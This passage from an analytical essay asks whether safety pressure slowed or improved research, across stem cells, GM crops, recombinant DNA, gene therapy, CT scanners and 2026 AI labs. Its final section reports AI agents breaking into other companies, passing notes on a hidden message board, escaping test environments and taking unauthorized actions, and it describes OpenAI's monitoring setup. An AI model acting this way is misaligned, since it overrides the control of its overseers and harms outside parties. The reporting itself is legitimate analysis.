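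The addresses on scientists' papers are a better guide to who moved, and they show no lasting exodus after 2001. Moves abroad by embryonic stem cell researchers rose briefly in 2003, but the rise was small enough that it could have been chance. Among researchers outside California who changed cities, the share who moved to California rose from about 5 percent in 2003 to 12 percent in 2006, then fell back. Some scientists moved for California's funding, but most of the shift in research came from people who stayed where they were and found new funders, partners or subjects.

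Levine later studied what happens when scientists do not know which rules will apply. In August 2010 a federal judge stopped all federal funding for embryonic stem cell research, and the NIH resumed it in September while the case continued. That November Levine surveyed 370 stem cell scientists. California Healthline's *Survey* reports that 50 (14 percent) said they were delaying work with embryonic cells, 34 (9 percent) said they were shifting away from it, and 44 (12 percent) said that uncertainty was impeding their research. The sample included people who worked only with other cells.

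More stem cell scientists reported substantial effects from the continuing uncertainty than from the brief halt, according to Cell Press's *Ongoing policy uncertainty is detrimental for stem cell scientists* (2011). That makes sense, because a laboratory can survive a few weeks without a grant but may hesitate to hire someone for a five-year project that a court could end. The scientists may have exaggerated somewhat, since they knew the legal dispute was partly about how much harm they had suffered.

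The uncertainty has since returned. In April 2026 the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) objected that the NIH had stopped accepting new cell lines for its registry of approved lines and was considering relying less on such cells.

### Modified crops in Europe

European limits on genetically modified (GM) crops were partly about safety. From October 1998 the European Union approved no new GM crops for sale, and in June 1999 several governments said they would block approvals until stricter rules on safety, labelling and tracing were in place. Scientists could still apply to grow experimental plants outdoors, but applications fell by 76 percent between 1998 and 2001, from about 250 a year to 61 (Lheureux and Menrad, 2004, *A decade of European field trials with genetically modified plants*).

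In the United States, the number of trials was still increasing. The two counts are not directly comparable, because a European application could cover several years while American rules required one for every year. Lheureux and Menrad conclude that the United States had no similar decline even after allowing for this difference.

Companies pay for field trials mainly to get a crop approved, so they had little reason to continue without a prospect of approval. In a survey for the European Commission, 39 percent of respondents said they had cancelled GM research projects in the previous four years, according to Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology*. In the private sector the figure was 61 percent. About 22 percent gave legal uncertainty as their main reason, according to Times Higher Education's *EU sees marked decrease in GM crop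 field trials* (2003). Consumers' dislike of GM food would also have discouraged companies, even without the moratorium.

Some research continued indoors. Plants that make medicines accounted for 11 percent of European laboratory projects on GM plants, but there were only 16 European applications to grow them outdoors between 1991 and 2001. The United States issued 198 permits for such plants between 1991 and mid-2002. Trials of plants with altered starch or oils declined in both Europe and the United States, so the European moratorium may not have caused that decline.

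Applications did not return to their old level after the moratorium ended in 2004. Europe received just over 100 in 2009. In the first five months of 2012 it received 41, of which 30 came from Spain and only ten concerned plants with new or improved traits, according to WATTAgNet's *EU researching fewer new genetically modified plants* (2012). Some companies did leave. In January 2012 the German firm BASF announced that it would move the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina and stop developing crops solely for Europe. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the cancelled projects restarted elsewhere, and American trials might have grown as fast without Europe's moratorium.

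### When research moves and when it stops

Research is most likely to move when someone else will pay for it, the law allows it and people in the new place already have the necessary skills. American stem cell scientists had all three. The crop companies could move to America, but small European firms and university scientists who studied European crops for European farmers had less reason or ability to follow.

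National laws seem to have reduced embryonic stem cell research more than the American funding limit did. Countries that Vakili and colleagues classed as restrictive, including Germany, France and Italy, produced only 11 percent of research on human embryonic stem cells between 1999 and 2010, but 28 percent of other stem cell research. This group includes Japan, which Moon and Cho call permissive. Without Japan the figures are 7 and 19 percent, so the gap remains. Scientists in these countries may have shared the public's objections, in which case the laws did not cause the whole gap.

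These shares cannot show how much research the world lost. The loss could range from nothing, if scientists elsewhere did all the work that those in restrictive countries would have done, to roughly estimated losses of over 400 papers, if they did none of it. The estimate starts from the roughly 1,640 papers that the other countries published. If those papers had been 72 percent of the total, as in other stem cell research, the total would have been about 2,280 instead of 1,847.

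The effect of a restriction also depends on how long it lasts. Donors and universities needed about three years to replace enough federal money for American research to begin recovering. A moratorium of a few months will usually end before anyone can build a new laboratory, so it mostly delays work. A restriction that lasts for years gives scientists time to leave, and Europe's experience with crops suggests that they may not return after it ends.

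The effect of a safety rule also depends on how carefully people work in the new place. Suppose a country bans a dangerous kind of experiment, a fraction L of the banned projects restarts abroad, and each then carries k times its former risk. The remaining risk is L × k times the original. If half the projects move to equally safe laboratories, the ban halves the risk. If those laboratories are twice as dangerous, L × k is 1 and the ban does not reduce the worldwide risk. The country that imposed it may still avoid local accidents, but it would remain exposed to a pandemic that began abroad.

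## Did safety demands lead to better methods?

A safer method lowers the risk wherever scientists adopt it, while a ban may only move dangerous experiments abroad. Researchers in genetic engineering, gene therapy and X-ray imaging all changed their methods after safety alarms, and heart researchers changed theirs after a demand for more honest reporting. It is harder to show that the pressure caused these changes, since methods in a young field tend to improve anyway.

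### Weakened bacteria and graded containment

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a monkey tumour virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. Because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, the biologist Robert Pollack feared that the altered bacteria could spread cancer genes among people, and Mertz dropped the plan. It relied on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different organisms. By 1974 other scientists in California had used the technique to copy frog genes in bacteria, which suggested that bacteria could one day make human hormones.

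That July, Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to hold off on experiments that gave bacteria new types of antibiotic resistance or that joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). The moratorium lasted seven months, until scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most work with precautions matched to the estimated danger.

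The NIH turned this into guidelines in 1976, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4, the strictest. Scientists also had to use organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. *Trust in Science* explains that scientists could only find out how dangerous the technique was by using it, and that containment let them start doing so at a lower risk.

Roy Curtiss and colleagues built a strain of *E. coli* called χ1776 for this purpose. It could not make two substances it needed to grow, and it was so sensitive to bile that it could not colonise a mammal's gut, according to *Safety by design*. Biologists judge such strains by their escape frequency, the share of cells that overcome the restriction, for example by mutating. Suppose that one cell in 100 million escapes. A dense ten-litre culture contains about 10 trillion cells, so the expected number of escapes is

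10¹³ × 10⁻⁸ = 100,000.

If the strain has two independent restrictions of this kind, the number falls to

10¹³ × 10⁻⁸ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.001.

Scientists later gave up χ1776 for strains that were easier to work with, but they still use bacteria that cannot make a nutrient they need, both as a safeguard and as a research tool. A scientist can attach the missing gene to the DNA being inserted, so that only cells that take up the new DNA survive. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA* reports that biologists had studied organisms with such needs since 1941, so safety worries don't deserve all the credit for this method, although χ1776 itself was a response to them.

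### The insulin race

The guidelines most hindered scientists who wanted to copy human genes, which required a P4 laboratory. Three teams were racing to make insulin in bacteria, and each dealt with the rules differently. Walter Gilbert of Harvard took his experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory. At the University of California, San Francisco, a researcher copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The team learned of the breach in February 1977 but kept working with the material for another month, and eventually destroyed it. An observer in a laboratory at the same university wrote that it "seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

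Genentech contracted chemists at the City of Hope Hospital in southern California to build the insulin gene artificially. The guidelines mainly covered unknown fragments of natural DNA, so a gene assembled from scratch avoided most of the restrictions. Arthur Riggs, who helped lead the chemists, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan". Genentech's bacteria produced human insulin in 1978, and Yi describes the patents on artificial genes as fundamental to the industry. The rules therefore hastened a valuable method, though nobody intended them to. Riggs and his colleague Keiichi Itakura were already experts in making DNA, so someone would probably have tried the idea before long.

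In late 1978 the NIH began to relax the guidelines. Biologists had discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain interruptions, called introns, which bacteria cannot remove. Bacteria that picked up an animal gene were therefore unlikely to make the protein it encoded.

James Watson, who had helped to call for the moratorium, later dismissed it as "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations. By 1977 the political dispute left Berg little time for research. Watson's view has some support, since Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis linked to recombinant DNA. That could be because the precautions worked or because the technique was harmless, and in 1974 nobody could know which would prove true. Pausing for seven months to find out more was reasonable. The strict guidelines of the following years are harder to defend, because they led one team to work abroad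 and gave another a reason to cheat.

Other critics think Asilomar narrowed the debate. David Baltimore of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened the meeting by excluding the genetic engineering of people and military uses. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control of the research, but did not. Stanford had also applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and most scientists in the field did not know about the application. The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree on containment in less than four days. It also left companies outside the resulting rules, because the NIH could bind only the scientists it funded.

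In 2025, fifty years after the Asilomar conference, the historian of science Benjamin Hurlbut argued in *Science* (republished by the Center for Genetics and Society) that the conference's main legacy was the idea that scientists should govern themselves. Its technical legacy may be growing less useful. Greenfieldboyce (2025) reports from an anniversary meeting that researchers now imagine engineered bacteria that live in concrete and repair its cracks. A strain designed to die outdoors, like χ1776, could not do this.

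### Did clear rules attract companies to Cambridge?

Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, made its own rules for recombinant DNA research. In June 1976 a newspaper reported that Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory for this work. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, called public hearings. *David Clem* (Scheffler, 2023) describes how one councillor pressed the scientists on why they wanted to do the research in a crowded city. The council imposed a three-month moratorium and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor.

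In early 1977 the council followed the board's advice and allowed the research, but banned P4 work and added requirements to the NIH guidelines. Even Vellucci voted for the ordinance, according to The Harvard Crimson. Baltimore complained that the ordinance forbade experiments that the NIH allowed. Until Harvard finished its new laboratory, its biologists had to borrow space at MIT or in New York.

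In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) argues that Cambridge's ordinance later helped to make Greater Boston the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. When Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, it found nothing suitable in Somerville, and officials in Malden were worried about its plans. According to an internal document, Cambridge had stricter rules but had already been through its dispute over DNA, while the surrounding towns were uncertain. Biogen told Cambridge that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance in 1978, and then helped to shape a replacement that covered manufacturing.

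The Genetics Institute, a company founded by a Harvard biochemist, first tried to open in towns that had no rules for its research. In Somerville, about 200 people came to discuss its plans, and officials refused a permit and seemed ready to ban the research. The company opened in Boston after another fight with residents, but it had no room for manufacturing there and moved to Cambridge in 1982.

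A simple calculation shows why a company might prefer strict rules. Suppose that complying with Cambridge's rules adds $500,000 to the cost of a laboratory. A town without rules is cheaper, but residents there might get the laboratory closed after construction, which would cost the company $8 million. Cambridge is the better choice if the chance of closure is above

$500,000 ÷ $8,000,000 = 6.25 percent.

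Biogen's negotiations fit this reasoning. It accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees, but objected to renewing its permit every year, because the city could then have shut down a plant that had cost Biogen millions. The council settled for an annual inspection. Banks and landlords later asked the city for proof that a company had been through the approval process before risking money on its building.

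But companies also had other reasons to come. Biogen's American advisers insisted on being near Harvard or MIT, which in practice meant Cambridge, and MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) also names the universities as a cause. In California, Genentech chose an industrial suburb partly to avoid protesters who might demand regulation, and the industry grew quickly there too. The Harvard Crimson (1980) reported that new manufacturing rules could drive Biogen out of Cambridge. Ten years later, two thirds of companies surveyed in Massachusetts still worried that local rules would be an obstacle.

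The ordinance clearly did not keep the industry away, and it probably helped Cambridge win companies from its neighbours. There is much less reason to think that it made the region's industry larger. Companies valued the ordinance partly because it protected them from local politicians, who had earlier threatened to ban the work.

The rules also improved practice somewhat. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it into sewers, some of which were leaky wooden pipes over 100 years old. But in June 1982 one of its technicians poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink.

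### Gene therapy after Jesse Gelsinger

Gene therapy treats a disease by giving cells a working gene, usually inside a modified virus called a vector. In a 1999 trial, doctors used an adenovirus to give the missing gene to Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder. His immune system reacted so severely that he died of organ failure four days later. Two monkeys had developed similar fatal liver damage in earlier tests, according to *CRISPR Gene Therapy*.

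A different vector, a retrovirus, caused the next disaster. Retroviruses insert the new gene into the cell's own chromosomes. Doctors used one to treat the blood stem cells of children with SCID-X1, an immune deficiency that leaves them with almost no defence against infection. In some children the new gene landed near the gene *LMO2* and switched it on, which can cause cancer. Five of 20 patients developed leukaemia within two to six years, according to *Gene Therapy for Retinal Degenerative Diseases*, and one died. A sixth case appeared about 15 years later.

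In January 2003 the FDA halted trials that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. It eased the halt in April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update*. The loss of funding lasted much longer. Lundstrom (2019), in *Gene Therapy Today and Tomorrow*, recalls that funding fell and drug companies largely withdrew, and *Biological Barriers for Drug Delivery and Development of Innovative Therapeutic Approaches* describes a near standstill in development. Neither gives figures. Some investors would probably have left anyway, because the field had delivered far less than it promised in the 1990s and biotechnology shares crashed after 2000.

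The researchers who stayed worked on safer vectors. Many turned to adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which usually provoke a weaker immune reaction than adenoviruses and mostly leave the new gene outside the chromosomes. Others redesigned retroviruses to make them less likely to switch on neighbouring genes, or used a related group called lentiviruses. In 2012 European regulators approved their first gene therapy, which used an AAV, and by the end of 2024 there were 55 approved products, according to *The Era of Gene Therapy*.

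Safety pressure was a major reason scientists changed vectors, but they were developing the alternatives before the deaths. They used AAVs and lentiviruses to treat animals' eyes in the 1990s. The pressure seems to have moved effort from one existing technology to another.

The 13 years between Gelsinger's death and the first European approval were not all lost to the safety alarm. If safer vectors needed ten years of development anyway, the alarm delayed approval by at most three. It may even have saved time by ending work on vectors that could not have succeeded. Adenoviruses, for example, provoke too strong an immune reaction for most lifelong gene replacement, though the same property later made them useful in vaccines.

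The harm caused by delay also depended on the disease. Gelsinger could control his illness with diet and drugs, so he had little reason to accept a risk of death. Children with SCID-X1 usually die young without treatment, and a transplant from a poorly matched donor is dangerous. For some of them, even a 30 percent risk of leukaemia could have been worth accepting. Investors who abandoned the whole field did not take these differences between diseases into account.

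The newer vectors are safer but still have serious risks. In 2014 Salima Hacein-Bey-Abina and colleagues reported no leukaemia among nine boys with SCID-X1 who had received a redesigned retrovirus, but they had followed the boys for only about one to three years, too short to rule it out. In 2024 Christine Duncan and colleagues reported blood cancers in seven of 67 boys who had received a lentivirus to treat a brain disease. In 2025 two boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died of liver failure after receiving Elevidys, an AAV treatment given at very high doses. In July of that year the FDA asked Sarepta, the drug's maker, to stop shipping it. The agency soon let shipments resume for patients who could still walk, and in November it restricted the treatment to those patients.

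The response in 2025 was much more selective than the one after 1999. Regulators could identify which patients were at greatest risk, and the field had enough working products that one failure no longer discredited the rest. But press coverage can still cause a wider retreat. *Small populations, big impact* argues that disproportionate reactions to bad news have at times delayed treatments for people with no other option.

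### Scanners that use less radiation

The publicity about overdoses from CT scanners in 2009 provides better evidence of cause, because Galasso and Luo could compare safety inventions with others made at the same time. They followed eight classes of safety patents and 132 other classes for radiation-based diagnostic devices from 2005 to 2015. After the scandal, each safety class gained 1.78 patents a year relative to the others. Without it, they estimate, the average would have been 1.63 a year, so the increase is

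1.78 ÷ 1.63 ≈ 1.09, or about 110 percent.

The estimated increase ranges from 36 to 87 percent when the comparison is instead with patents on magnetic resonance imaging, ultrasound or medical implants. The lowest figure excludes every firm that patented both radiation devices and implants, which removes more than half of the safety patents. Galasso and Luo also estimate that manufacturers submitted 30 percent more new radiation devices for approval, and almost all of that growth came from applications that mentioned the radiation dose.

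Some improvements were simple, such as displays that show the dose and alarms that sound when it is too high. A more important one changed how scanners turn X-ray measurements into a picture. The standard method does this in a single pass and needs a lot of radiation for a clear image. Iterative reconstruction starts with a guess at the image, then repeatedly compares it with the measurements and corrects it, which can reduce the dose by up to 90 percent. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s but set it aside because it took about 45 minutes to produce one image slice, compared with 30 seconds for the standard method. After 2010, applicants mentioned a reduced dose in 38 of 66 applications for CT products with iterative reconstruction and in none of the 118 for products without it.

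Customers seem to have driven this change. Relative to other scans, doctors ordered about 20 percent fewer high-radiation scans for older Americans, and hospitals became about 25 percent more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine. The FDA's recommendations and the industry's new standards covered only the simple improvements, so regulation does not explain why manufacturers went further. Cheaper computing must have helped make iterative reconstruction practical, and might have brought it back eventually, but it does not explain why doctors became more reluctant to order scans.

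Images from the new method looked smooth and artificial at first, and by one estimate radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them. Some of the scans doctors avoided would probably have found something important. Galasso and Luo did not measure cancers prevented or diagnoses missed, so their study shows that scanners improved but not how much patients benefited.

Safety patenting rose by 280 percent among the five largest manufacturers and by 110 percent among smaller inventors. More new firms may also have entered the market, but the evidence for that is weak. Large firms can therefore gain from a safety alarm even when it does not lead to costly rules, because they have the engineers and customers to respond quickly.

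### Declaring the outcome in advance

Pressure for honesty can change methods too. A trial that measures many outcomes gives its researchers many chances to find something that looks like success. Under the usual statistical test, a useless treatment has a 2.5 percent chance of seeming to help on any one outcome. If a trial measures ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks good is

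1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22, or 22 percent.

Researchers who choose a trial's main outcome after seeing the results can pick whichever looks best. To prevent this, they can register the trial by publicly stating its main outcome before they know the results. A 1997 US law created the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and leading medical journals later refused to publish unregistered trials.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Before 2000, when none of the trials were registered in advance, 17 of 30 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. From 2000 on, when all were registered in advance, two of 25 (8 percent) did.

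The later trials' other outcomes are the best evidence that registration mattered. Twelve of the 25 trials reported a significant benefit on some heart-related measure that was not the main one. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main one, 12 to 14 trials could have claimed success, depending on whether the two successful trials are among the 12. That would be 48 to 56 percent, close to the earlier rate.

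Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge that the comparison cannot prove registration caused the fall. Registration began for all the trials at the same time, so anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Ordinary heart care had improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The NHLBI had also become more involved in designing trials and may have chosen questions whose answers were less certain.

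The share of trials finding a benefit also fell among those that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes and similar events. In a rough sorting by main outcome, seven of 14 such trials found a benefit before 2000, and one of 21 did afterwards. The overall fall is therefore not well explained by the fact that many earlier trials measured things like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which are easier to change than the death rate.

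Many of the treatments behind the 17 earlier successes probably worked. If a treatment had no effect, choosing the best of ten outcomes would produce success in only 22 percent of trials, well short of 57 percent. The 8 percent rate is also not typical of large registered trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reports that 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28 percent, found a significant benefit on their main outcome.

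If registration did cause much of the fall, it made heart research more reliable, even though the field looked less successful. It placed little burden on researchers, who can still measure anything they like but must say beforehand which result will count.

### When pressure improves a method

Safety demands improved methods most where people could measure the problem. A scanner can display its dose, and doctors can count cases of leukaemia and find where a virus inserted its gene. The biologists at Asilomar had no injuries to study. They could test whether a weakened strain survived outside the laboratory, but they could not tell whether an ordinary strain would have hurt anyone.

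A usable alternative often existed before safety became a major concern. Iterative reconstruction and AAVs both had drawbacks that kept them from wide use until people began to care more about safety. This suggests that safety pressure speeds up the adoption of safer methods more than their invention, and that it will do less for a field that has no such alternative available. Genentech's artificial genes are a partial exception, though the chemists already had most of the necessary skills.

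Someone also has to pay for the safer method or insist on it. Hospitals bought better scanners, journals demanded registration, and the University of California paid for its chemists' protective equipment. Gene therapy lost many of its funders when it most needed money for safer vectors, which is probably why it took so long to improve.

Precautions hinder research less when regulators can relax them. The NIH began to loosen its recombinant DNA guidelines after about two years, once biologists had learned more about how genes work. If the agency had never revised its first guesses about the danger, scientists might still need a maximum-containment (P4) laboratory to copy a human gene.

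## Has AI research slowed, shifted or improved?

The long-term effects of pausing AI development over safety are still unknown. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI first paused part of its development over safety in the summer of 2026, only a few months ago. Genetic engineers, by contrast, have had fifty years to find out which of their precautions mattered. Counts of AI safety staff and papers go back further than the pause, and so does the dispute over whether alignment research helped to create today's chatbots.

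### Two years of progress in one

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Progress on less clearly specified work may have been slower.

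METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

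Progress was fast even in the earlier period. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found that the best score by any company had been growing almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with the research caused about 80 percent of it. Without that help, Anthropic's pace would have been about

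1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.8) = 1.18 times the earlier one.

On this estimate, AI's contribution is large enough to easily hide a loss of several percent to safety work. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers.

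### What the pauses cost

The main interruptions of 2026 were short:

| When | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to July | Anthropic | Access to its two most advanced models | 19 days |
| Summer | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks |
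| September to October | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | 11 days |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good results. Only the June interruption was compulsory. The US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw the two models on 12 June and let them return on 1 July, as Lawfare described that October. The order kept customers from using finished models, so it may not have delayed the next ones. It would, however, have held up any outside researcher who relied on the withdrawn models.

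OpenAI's two pauses add up to 25 days, or 7 percent of a year. If OpenAI was making progress twice as fast as before, it lost as much in those 25 days as it would previously have made in 50. A field therefore loses more progress to a pause of the same length when it is moving quickly.

Smaller training runs and product work continued in August despite the pauses, but some work stayed on hold for longer than the headline two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still waiting, and that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Forlini that the computing power used to investigate the July break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

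The lasting cost may be larger than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it watches. As an illustration, suppose that half of OpenAI's research computing goes to activity it must monitor. For every 100 units of research it then needs ten units of monitoring, and a fixed budget pays for only

100 ÷ 110 ≈ 91 percent

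as much research as before. If progress were proportional to computing power, the company would lose the equivalent of 33 days every year, more than it lost in the two pauses together. The true loss is probably smaller, because researchers would give up their least useful experiments first.

None of these costs would be obvious from benchmark scores. Suppose that safety work took away a fifth of the progress a company could have made this year, and none in earlier years. If its models then improved 1.9 times as fast as before, they could have improved

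1.9 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 2.4 times as fast

without that work. An observer who saw only the 1.9 might conclude that safety had cost nothing. METR's data also stop in October, so they could hardly show the effect of a September pause on models that come out later.

A difference-in-differences study would compare OpenAI with similar companies that kept training, but few companies were unaffected. Anthropic also paused some of its training, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Meta had found its own models escaping from test environments. Any of the others might have gained customers or staff because of OpenAI's trouble.

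It is also unclear how much of the delay came from emphasis on risk. OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies, so its engineers had to repair their systems regardless of anyone's views on extinction. But the company had also committed, in an older internal policy, to pause if a model reached a "Critical" level of hacking ability. In August it judged that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached that level, although Astra had played no part in the break-in. That part of the delay did come from an earlier decision about risk.

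Voluntary pauses will probably stay short while companies compete. Fortune (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to look attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers leave for a more capable model. OpenAI expects to pause again, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

### More safety staff and more safety papers

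In 2022 about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety, 300 of them on technical research and 100 on policy and related work. By 2025 there were about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy and related work. The technical group therefore grew by about 26 percent a year and the policy group by about 71 percent.

These totals are rough. The 2025 figure is the sum of estimates for 115 organisations, many of them guessed from the organisations' websites. It leaves out people who study safety at places that don't describe themselves as safety organisations, including many Chinese institutes. It counts ten technical staff at one Berkeley centre, which put its own number at about 18. It also includes some people at broad research centres who mostly study other subjects.

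Papers show the field's direction better, because measuring a topic as a share of all papers accounts for the field's growth. The papers counted here are all 55,794 accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety; reliability and truthfulness; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities.

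| Year | Safety papers | All other papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

The number of papers not classed as safety research more than doubled between 2022 and 2025. If safety's share had stayed at its 2022 level, there would have been about 118 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744. Even if each of the 626 extra papers displaced one on another topic, the rest of the field lost only about 5 percent of the places at these conferences.

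Some of the shift may be relabelling. Health researchers removed contentious words from their NIH applications, and AI researchers now have a reason to add safety terms to their work, because safety is fashionable and attracts grants. The model had only titles and abstracts, so it could not always tell new subjects from new descriptions of old ones. The boundary between safety and reliability is also vague. Nearly half of the safety papers are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) or about training models to behave as intended, and companies want both for commercial reasons. Only 34 papers are about models that scheme or deceive, and nine are about ways to control a model that cannot be trusted.

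Most of the growth came from people outside the dedicated safety groups. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with about 150 of the 954 in 2026 whose full text was available. That suggests ordinary machine-learning researchers took up the subject. Companies often publish their safety work elsewhere or keep it private, so the conference papers leave out much of it.

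A more direct measure of a frontier lab's direction would be how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. According to Bot Mutiny, METR had planned to check this at Anthropic, but the company dropped the check partway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion.

### Extinction warnings and present harms

Critics who think talk of extinction is a diversion worry more about the neglect of bias, deepfakes and lost jobs than about capabilities research. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such talk makes the public less concerned about present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, they showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a cause of harm today, or a benefit, then asked how worried they were about various dangers.

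Hoes and Gilardi ran large experiments, with plans published in advance, and found that headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. People were much more worried about immediate harms to begin with. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people who start to fear one danger stop caring about others.

The study is weak evidence about the effects of years of repeated coverage, because participants saw only a few headlines. It also doesn't show how researchers or funders behave. Because budgets are limited, a foundation officer with $10 million for AI might read about extinction, remain just as concerned about biased hiring software, and still move $4 million from work on hiring bias to work on extinction risk. Testing the critics' claim about research would require tracking grants, or comparing the share of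 conference papers on ethics and fairness before and after the extinction warnings of 2023.

### Resignations and recruits

Fear of AI has led some people to join frontier labs and others to leave them. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling future systems, resigned and complained that the company had put products ahead of safety. Within two weeks he had joined Anthropic to do similar work. His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left OpenAI the same week and founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. That August Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of OpenAI's systems were still there.

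The resignations continued in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, left in February with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. Jacob Coxon's post followed in September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, lists resignations among the events that came before Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with its rivals. So a resignation can affect a field beyond the loss of one person's work, although the break-in was probably a stronger reason for Altman's change of mind.

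These cases do not show that AI is losing talent. Leike and Sutskever stayed in the field, and Sutskever co-founded a competitor to OpenAI. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that eight engineers left OpenAI for Anthropic for every one who went the other way. Anthropic's reputation for safety may have attracted some of them. But OpenAI was also the larger company, so it would have lost more engineers than it gained even if the same share of each company's engineers had moved to the other. That would explain the whole ratio only if OpenAI had eight times as many engineers, which it probably did not. SignalFire also found that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of its recent hires and Google DeepMind 78 percent, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI. DeepMind does not present itself mainly as a safety company, so pay, products and management may matter at least as much as a reputation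 for safety.

In the largest recorded shift, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work after the incidents of July 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). That is more than an eighth of the estimated number of people working on AI safety worldwide in 2025. Product teams stopped developing new features, and some pre-training researchers turned to safeguards. The change was temporary, since the teams could return once they had met certain security standards. It also included work, such as privacy, that any software company does.

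### New safeguards and another escape

OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other notes on a hidden message board for months before the July break-in. At the time, the company monitored only the activity it considered riskiest. It now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to its more capable models. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a concern. If staff cannot rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the run.

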